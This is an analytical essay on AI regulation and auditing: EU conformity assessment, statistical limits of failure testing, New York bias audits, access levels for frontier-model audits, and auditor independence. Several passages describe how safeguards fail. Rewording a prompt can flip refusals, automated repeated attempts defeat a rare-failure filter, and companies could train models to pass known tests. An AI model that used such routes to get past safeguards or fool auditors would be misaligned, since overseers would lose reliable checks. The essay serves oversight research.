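The EU relies on registration for systems with listed uses. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must record its reasons before sale and enter the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission, the record must identify the listed use and the exemption condition the system meets, and say why the system does not profile people. National authorities can demand this record, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council kept the duty to register,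 which they called crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

A register of this kind would fill part of the gap that Wright and colleagues found in New York, because researchers could see which companies had claimed an exemption. It would not include every doubtful case, because a provider registers an exempt system only if it accepts that the system has a listed use. A provider that decides its software is not AI, or was never meant for hiring, would not register it.

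The Commission must also review the list of uses every year, and it can add or remove uses, or change the exemption's conditions, without a new statute. This helps when legislators have overlooked a kind of software, but not when a provider misdescribes a product whose use is already listed.

Capability triggers would come closest to what legislators care about. A law could impose extra duties once a model can, for instance, give a beginner real help in making a pathogen. The AI Act already defines systemic risk partly by capability. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best in performance. Unlike a fixed number of operations, this definition would not go out of date as algorithms improve. But a developer would have to know how its model compares with its rivals' models, some of which are secret.

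A developer also cannot know whether a capability trigger applies until it has tested the model, so the trigger cannot determine who must test. The sensible solution is to use a computation threshold to decide which developers must run the tests, and the results to decide which have further obligations. Developers of small models would then not have to test unless a regulator designated them, and a model whose results understated its capabilities would be placed in too low a tier.

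## Whether tests and audits can show that a system is safe enough

Once a system is in the high-risk tier, its provider has to show that it meets the requirements. The EU's detailed procedure for this specifies which documents the provider must write and who checks them, but it sets no limit on how often the system may be wrong.

### How conformity assessment works

A provider of a tool that ranks job applicants starts by compiling a technical file, whose contents the AI Act lists in an annex. The file describes the tool's purpose and design, the origin of its training data, the risks the provider found, and how a recruiter can oversee the tool. It also includes signed and dated test reports, with the accuracy measures the provider used and the results for the groups of people the tool will be used on.

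For a hiring tool, the provider then carries out what the Act calls internal control. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the file meets each requirement, and that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the file. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the file for ten years. An authority can demand it later, but no outsider has to read it before the tool goes on sale.

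Some systems, including many medical devices, need an outside assessment by a notified body, a private organisation authorised by an EU state. A provider of a biometric system can avoid this assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications that the Commission can issue when standards are missing.

The notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical file. It can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests, or run its own. It can access the trained model only if it gives reasons and has exhausted every other reasonable way to check compliance. So even the Act's outside assessment starts with evidence that the provider chose and wrote up.

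### One finished standard

A harmonised standard is supposed to define what counts as enough evidence from a provider. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to deliver the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. They missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then one standard was in place, and the rest were still in development.

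The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, including how a company should organise its design work, documentation and controls. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission accepted it. A company that organises all this well can still sell a hiring tool that ranks people badly, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

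A standard also creates a presumption of compliance only for the requirements it covers. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies links that presumption to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for the system itself, such as data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. EN 18286 mainly addresses Article 17, which covers how the provider manages its work. A provider that follows EN 18286 still has to work out on its own how to prove that its system is accurate enough.

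Providers will have little time to prepare for the next standards. As of mid-2026, CEN-CENELEC planned to publish its cybersecurity standard, then still a draft (*prEN 18282*), on 12 January 2027. If the Commission takes as long over it as it took over EN 18286, the standard will have legal effect in mid-April. Providers of hiring and credit systems would then have less than eight months to apply it before their duties begin in December.

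To save time, the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip its final formal vote if national members had approved it at the previous stage, the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. The first version of a standard may therefore contain faults that reviewers pointed out, and a provider that designs its tests around that version may soon have to change them. The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

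Providers can still comply when standards are late. The hiring provider can carry out internal control without them, but it must choose its own measures and defend them if an authority disagrees. A biometric provider has to find a notified body, unless the Commission has issued substitute specifications. The European Union acknowledged in the recitals of the Omnibus that member states were also late in setting up their arrangements for conformity assessment, so notified bodies may be scarce.

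By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to its code of practice instead, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

No major AI law sets an acceptable failure rate. The AI Act comes closest in Article 9, which requires providers to test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that are set in advance and suit the system's purpose. Providers choose these thresholds themselves, so a tool could pass at a company that accepts one misjudged applicant in fifty, while an identical tool fails at a competitor that accepts only one in five hundred.

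Suppose an authority did set a limit. If a system fails at a rate *p*, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly accept a 5 percent risk that luck will mislead them. They therefore look for the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

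If a system completes n trials without failing, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 300 such trials, that limit is about 1 percent. If the system fails once, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and the tester needs about 470 trials to show the same 1 percent limit.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
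|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Almost any company could run the number of tests in the first two rows. A provider of credit-scoring software could test 3,000 past applications in an afternoon, so the number of tests alone would not prevent it from proving a modest failure rate. Whether the third row is feasible depends on how the tester recognises a failure. A computer can check 300,000 answers to arithmetic questions quickly. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, as might happen with asylum files, the same number would take 50,000 hours, or nearly thirty years of full-time work for one person.

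A physical product cannot be tested for as long as the last row requires. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so even a thousand test vehicles would need more than three centuries. Aviation uses that limit for functions such as flight control, and its engineers supplement trials by inspecting the code line by line and adding backups. If two independent controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Both methods are harder to use with neural networks. Nobody can read a network's weights as an engineer reads code, and two networks trained on similar data may fail on the same input, so the second may add little protection.

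The formula also works only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector never fails by day but misses one pedestrian in 1,000 at night, and 1 percent of its encounters happen at night. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A company could run 300,000 daytime trials, or 3 million, see no failures, and report an excellent bound without ever testing the detector at night, when it fails. Making 3,000 small variations on each of 100 photographs does not produce 300,000 independent trials either, because all the variations on a photograph share whatever made the original easy or hard.

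Average failure rates are even less informative when someone is attacking the system. If a safeguard against helping with weapons fails on 1 in 100,000 random attempts, someone who automates 100,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. A real attacker would do better by learning from each refusal. A long run of successful tests is therefore weak evidence about a frontier model under deliberate attack, even though it is decent evidence about a credit-scoring tool that sees a steady stream of similar applicants.

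### A method for certifying neural networks

Levy and Perl propose dividing certification into a political stage and a technical one. In the first, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and defines the disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. In the second, testers measure whether the system stays within that rate. They don't need to see inside the network.

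The measurement uses RoMA, a statistical tool that Levy helped develop in earlier work. To test a pedestrian detector, a tester takes a photograph that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of it. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, a formula gives the chance that the network would misclassify an altered copy, even if it classified all the tested copies correctly.

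Suppose the network's confidence in the wrong answer averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network makes a mistake when that confidence passes 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average. If the values follow a bell curve, the chance of exceeding it is about one in a billion, so the tester appears to have measured the chance of a very rare event with perhaps a thousand copies. A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system gets its certificate if the total is below the authority's limit.

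The method's weak point is its assumption that scores follow a bell curve. A thousand scores can show that the middle of the distribution has roughly this shape, but they provide almost no evidence about events a million times rarer. Levy and Perl require a test for normality and allow a mathematical transformation when the data fail it, but they concede that some data still fail, including scores from language models when testers introduce typing errors. They also accept that random sampling can miss a narrow set of inputs on which the network fails badly, in which case the method would certify an unsafe system.

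Earlier experiments with RoMA gave good results on a much easier problem. On small networks of 300 neurons, built to avoid aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1 percent of the exact answer. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test with typing errors, RoMA estimated that a language model would keep its answer 94.44 percent of the time, and the true figure was 94.61 percent. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion, so these results don't show that RoMA can verify such a rate.

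Levy and Perl nevertheless use a target failure rate of one in a billion per hour in their main example, an automatic braking system. They describe the procedure without reporting a sample size or a measured failure rate, and they leave a full trial on a real system to future work. They calculate the margin for sampling error with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which they call "notoriously conservative", and say that developers can use it to calculate the sample size in advance. For a target of one in a billion with 99 percent confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion photographs, even if no disturbed copy ever fools the network.

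The certificate would also leave out mistakes the network makes in perfect conditions, because gRoMA starts from photographs that the network already classifies correctly. A detector that misses 2 percent of pedestrians in those conditions could still get an excellent score. The method does not measure fairness or resistance to deliberate attacks, and its guarantee no longer holds if real conditions differ from the ones the authority defined.

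The first stage is the more useful half of the proposal, and it does not depend on RoMA. If an authority published a limit of, say, 1 in 1,000 for a particular kind of system, a provider could test for it with ordinary methods, and a rival or regulator could repeat the test and prove the provider wrong. A technical file that describes a careful process contains no claim as definite for them to refute.

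### What 116 bias audits measured

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio but leaves much of the method open. They must calculate it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and hiring software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 40 percent, so the men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

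Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, though such a ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. In this example, the women's ratio is exactly 0.8. If one fewer woman had advanced, it would have been 0.78.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed every audit under the law that the researchers could find, 116 in 44 reports. Because the city keeps no public collection, they spent hundreds of hours between July 2023 and November 2024 searching employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies. They also searched auditors' websites, which often led to more reports. Some companies replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could check their data against it. They found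 audits for about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies.

In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the favourable results that Wright and colleagues reported in *Null Compliance*, where 96 percent of the ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has twenty, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of being low, the chance that at least one is low is about 56 percent. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. Some of them may reflect small groups, in which a few applicants can change the ratio a great deal.

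Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered those who had. The law requires auditors to leave them out of the calculation and report how many there were. Suppose another 20 women applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If none of them advanced, the women's true selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would be 0.67 rather than 0.8. If all of them advanced, the ratio would be 1.

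Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of range for every audit that disclosed the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8, including those that were already below it. The worst case is unlikely, because it assigns every missing person to a single group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28 percent. Many of the audits therefore cannot rule out discrimination, even by the law's own measure, though these figures don't show that the software discriminates.

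Other audits used data with little connection to real hiring. If an employer has too few past applicants for a meaningful calculation, the law allows "test data", which 16 percent of the reports used. One auditor used a random number generator to score imaginary applicants. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the audit would look fair however the software treated real applicants.

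Real data can mislead too, because the law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same software. Suppose one company interviews everyone who scores above 50 and another sets its cutoff at 90. The two could affect applicants very differently but publish the same audit. An employer can also rely on an audit that contains none of its own data. The researchers found that different employers had posted reports with identical results, apparently from the same analysis, and pooling may explain this.

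Auditors did not apply the basic formula consistently either. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because each group's rate is divided by the highest rate, yet 54 percent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. The auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants.

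Most of these faults have practical remedies. A city could define the formula precisely, ban invented scores and require each employer to report on its own applicants. Deciding what to audit is harder. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulation on hiring software that combines parts from several vendors. One company's program may extract skills from CVs, another's may rank the applicants, and the employer sets the cutoff. Each part can look fair even when the combination is not. Suppose a first filter has an impact ratio of 0.85 for women, and a second filter has the same ratio among the applicants who pass the first. Each filter satisfies the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio is 0.72, which falls below the required 0.8.

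An employer that knows who applied and who got an interview can calculate the overall ratio for such a system without understanding any of its parts. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that nobody could audit the system fully, even if every company involved cooperated, but that is too strong a claim about this measurement. The employer often cannot find out which vendor's software caused the disparity, though, and the New York law does not require vendors to help.

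### What outsiders miss by asking questions

For frontier models, an auditor often has only black-box access, which means sending the model questions and reading its answers. This can reveal a dangerous ability, but the results depend heavily on how the auditor asks. Levy and Perl cite research in which small formatting changes that didn't alter a prompt's meaning switched leading language models between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. A test that uses only one wording of each question could therefore miss failures that another wording would trigger. Testing many wordings helps, but no test can cover them all.

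*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains what auditors gain from deeper access to a model. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, or train it a little further to see whether an ability that seemed absent comes back. This last test matters most when a model has learned to refuse requests it could still answer, because someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals in the same way.

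Auditors also need to test versions of the model that customers never use. A chatbot may be trained to refuse to explain how to make a poison, or a separate filter may block the answer. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing versions without safeguards to show what could happen if the safeguards failed. They also want auditors to see internal risk assessments, incident reports and records of how the company used its computing power.

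Companies have good reason to worry about giving auditors a model's weights, since an auditor could leak them. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, much as advisers inspect confidential records before a merger. They can also use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that lets them test a model without copying it. The enclave also hides the tests from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

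### Auditing a model and auditing a company

An audit of a model covers how the model behaves in tests. An audit of an organisation also covers which models the company has, who can use them, and whether staff follow the company's written rules. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing organisations because a correct finding about one part of a company can be misleading about the whole.

A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still do harm when it runs as part of a larger program that breaks a task into many harmless-looking steps. A company may change a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the audit, so customers no longer use the version that auditors tested. Or it may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards that an auditor had approved. At least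 two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

A company-wide audit examines computing hardware and management as well as models, so it can find problems that questioning a model would not uncover. Records of computing power can reveal a large training run that the company did not mention, and interviews can reveal that managers routinely approve releases before the safety team has finished its work.

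Auditing an organisation does not replace testing its products. The EU's one finished standard applies to the organisation, and New York's bias audits examine the software but not how recruiters use it. A company could satisfy both and still treat applicants unfairly if its procedures were orderly, its audit used pooled data, and its recruiters set a cutoff that excluded most older candidates.

### Four levels of assurance

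Two auditors can both conclude that a company is managing its risks well, even if one spent three weeks sending questions to a model and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence such a conclusion deserves. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can still miss |
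|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals; samples of training records; safety documents; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
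| 3: high | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; continuous monitoring; power to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Records that nobody can alter undetected; inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, the auditor mostly believes what the company says. A typical conclusion might be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is better than self-assessment, but it would not count as an audit in some other industries. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving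 them.

The third level is the first that could detect most deliberate concealment. Auditors would follow major training runs and releases as they happened, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. The fourth level is meant for cases where the parties do not trust each other at all, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. It borrows from arms control verification.

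When Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, developers and evaluators had carried out only early pilots of the first level. Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to become possible by the middle of that year, if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on how to protect trade secrets. The third and fourth levels were not yet feasible. They suggested early and late 2027 as possible dates for these, if large investments began soon. These two levels would need some tools that nobody has invented yet, such as a reliable way to prove that a company has disclosed every large training run.

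The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second for the companies closest to the state of the art. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. The three state frontier laws set their threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that. The higher levels might cost several million dollars a year, which the largest developers could also afford.

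Cost is therefore not the main obstacle to better audits of frontier models. The second level already goes well beyond asking a model questions, but it relies on the company's honesty, and regulators would most need to catch a company that wanted to hide a dangerous model. Until the third level exists, a law can require audits that find negligence but cannot count on them to detect fraud.

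## Whether auditors can be kept independent of the companies they audit

An auditor with full access to a company can still write a false report, most obviously to keep the client. The company chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Suppose an audit earns $1 million a year and the client would normally stay for ten years. An auditor who reports a serious fault in the first year risks losing $9 million, while one who ignores it loses nothing unless somebody finds out. Honest auditors may therefore lose work to lenient ones, even if most auditors would prefer to tell the truth.

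Auditors' concern for their reputation works against this pressure but does not always overcome it. The campaign group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. Andersen approved them even though it had its reputation to lose. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

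### An experiment with 473 factories

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, provides the best evidence on whether changing how auditors are paid makes them more honest. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor who measures their air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

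Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
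- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

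Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than a spotless result would have. The new system cut the rate of false compliance reports by 80 percent, to about 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing bad auditors.

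The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had ignored them.

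Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so their results don't show how much each part contributed. They give reasons to think the parts depend on each other. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent them. With repeat visits alone, clients would still prefer lenient auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. A government that copied only one part might not get the same result.

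The new system also did not stop plants from avoiding audits altogether. In a typical year, about three in ten plants filed no report, with no clear difference between the two groups.

### From smoke to software

Engineers have a standard way to measure pollution, and the law sets a limit for the reading. If a second auditor's readings are consistently much higher than the first's, the first auditor has probably cheated or been careless. An AI auditor may instead have to judge whether a company adequately protected its models from theft, and two honest experts could disagree about that. Paying auditors to agree with a second opinion would then reward them for guessing what the other expert would say.

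Some AI audits, such as New York City's bias audits, are much closer to measuring smoke. They apply arithmetic to hiring records, so a second auditor with the same records should get the same answer. A few unannounced repeat audits would have exposed the auditor who gave random scores to imaginary applicants. A city could also assign auditors from a pool without settling any difficult question about AI.

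Repeating tests can check only part of an audit of a frontier model. In one respect, these tests are easier to repeat than smoke readings, because the developer can preserve the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, whereas smoke disperses. A state could therefore have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests, and link the auditor's pay to those results but not to the auditor's overall judgement.

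Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and hundreds of plants. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, the developer can cultivate good relations with all of them. Random assignment might also give an auditor a company whose technology it does not understand, which was hardly a problem when auditors were measuring smokestack emissions.

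### Visits that the company expects

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP had hired, certified the company's quality system. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or the implants themselves. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had put the implants into hundreds of thousands of women.

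PIP could deceive its auditor without corrupting it, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can hide the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. That same year the EU adopted a stricter medical device law, which requires an unannounced inspection of manufacturers at least once every five years.

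The AI Act forbids notified bodies from selling consultancy to the providers they assess. It requires periodic audits of a provider's quality management, but not unannounced visits. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, but if a biometric system needs an outside assessment and is going to be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority carries out the assessment.

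### A public board to inspect auditors

The United States dealt with its accounting scandals by supervising auditors while letting companies continue to choose and pay them. After Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act restricted the other services an auditor could sell to a client and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation supervised by the federal securities regulator. The board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Three former heads of the securities regulator wanted Congress to force companies to change auditors regularly, but the Act did not include this, as Duflo and colleagues note.

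The board's own results are mixed. Its staff reported that in 46 percent of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, two decades of supervision have not made poor audits rare, although supervision can uncover them before a client goes bankrupt.

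Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also call for standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. No American AI law yet includes all of these measures.

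### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the terms of the yearly outside audits that begin in 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor must follow accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

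These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, such as a developer promising a bonus for a clean report or an auditor owning shares in its client. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year. The audit provisions do not limit how many years an auditor may stay, and nobody has to repeat any of its work. The Gujarat system that produced 29 percent false reports had stricter rules on paper, because it limited repeat contracts and required a state certificate. An auditor of a famous AI company would attract far more public attention than an auditor of a dye factory, which may make it more careful, but this is not assured.

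The auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal duties on its safety framework, its reports on new models and its statements about catastrophic risk. Because the developer writes its own framework, an auditor can report that it skipped a test it had promised, but may have few grounds to object if the framework promises too little.

The law gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. It does not mention interviews or direct tests of a model, so auditors may have to argue that they need them. The developer may insist that auditors read documents on its premises, and may restrict taking notes and keeping copies. These restrictions are a sensible way to prevent leaks, but they would make the audit hard to check later. The American accounting board's inspectors rely on auditors' working papers,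 which a frontier AI auditor might not have.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor must also explain its methods and how it handled conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The company receives the report first. Within 30 days, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

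The company may black out whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If officials ask to see the report, the company may make the same redactions. The Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so it evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the law gives them no automatic right to one. Hiding a security weakness from the officials who enforce the law makes much less sense than hiding it from the public. In Gujarat, the regulator routinely received the auditor's report.

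### What California and the White House have added

California has written more detailed rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public register due by January 2029 will cover anyone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

To register, auditors must list their certifications, describe their services in up to 500 words and explain their methods. They do not have to pass an exam, and the register will state that California does not endorse them. The law's rules of conduct are more demanding. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who had a relevant job at the client in the past twelve months. They must keep their evidence for ten years and tell the client what they were unable to examine. The public and an auditor's employees can report misconduct,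 and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register.

Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after an audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a leading AI company can therefore write it a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. For someone on an auditor's salary, the prospect of that job could be a larger temptation than the audit firm's fee.

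AB 1405 also relies on complaints. The state may investigate after it receives a report of a violation, but the law does not require it to inspect a sample of audits. False audits often produce no complaint, because the client is happy with the result and nobody else has seen the evidence.

The companion law, SB 813, gives auditors with proven expertise a higher status, as independent verification organisations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must publish its criteria for this status by 1 January 2028, along with procedures for suspending an organisation that has conflicts of interest or has misrepresented its work. The companies being assessed can pay these organisations reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The working groups that advise on the criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.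 The groups will need the engineers' technical knowledge, but including them also gives future clients a say in who qualifies to examine them.

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer | The company |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer | Usually the company |
| Repeat checks | 20% of readings, unannounced | None required | None required |
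| Who receives the full report | The plant and the regulator | The developer | The company |

The White House Accord is the least demanding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that its six companies have promised to hire auditors, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The hiring deadline is a month before the deadline for minimum safety standards, so the companies will choose auditors before they have settled what the auditors should check. The companies also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January. That could help if the auditor reported directly to the committee rather than to the managers whose work it examined.

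### Grading independence

These laws treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading it from 0 to 3 in three respects. The scheme is designed for AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision, and for audits in which the auditor also uses AI.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the two sides share | Who could have altered the evidence |
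|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The AI system itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools | The operator or the company that supplies the AI |
| 2 | An outside firm that the client pays | A different model family, supplier and tools | Only someone who faked a record before it was locked |
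| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Only someone who broke the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a dishonest company needs only one weak point. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 3 for control, but if it used the client's AI model to examine records that the client's AI had written about itself, its overall grade would be 0.

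The technology column addresses a problem that financial auditors rarely face. An auditor may use AI to search millions of records, and two copies of the same model tend to miss the same things. More auditors don't help much if their errors are strongly correlated. If *n* auditors have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth only this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

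If the correlation between auditors is 0.5, nine auditors are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges rated text rather than auditing companies, so the figure may not carry over. If it does, an auditor could not solve the problem just by buying a model from a different supplier. Switching suppliers might also require the auditor to send an AI company's secrets to a rival's model, which the client would have good reason to refuse.

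The paper calculates how often different kinds of audit would find and report a fault that the audited system had missed. In one example, a company's internal team checks an AI agent with a second agent from the same model family. The paper assumes that 90 percent of the second agent's misses have causes it shares with the first, and that the team reports 60 percent of what it catches. Under these assumptions, the second agent catches about 10 percent of the faults the first missed, and the team reports about 6 percent. Nobody has measured these results in real audits.

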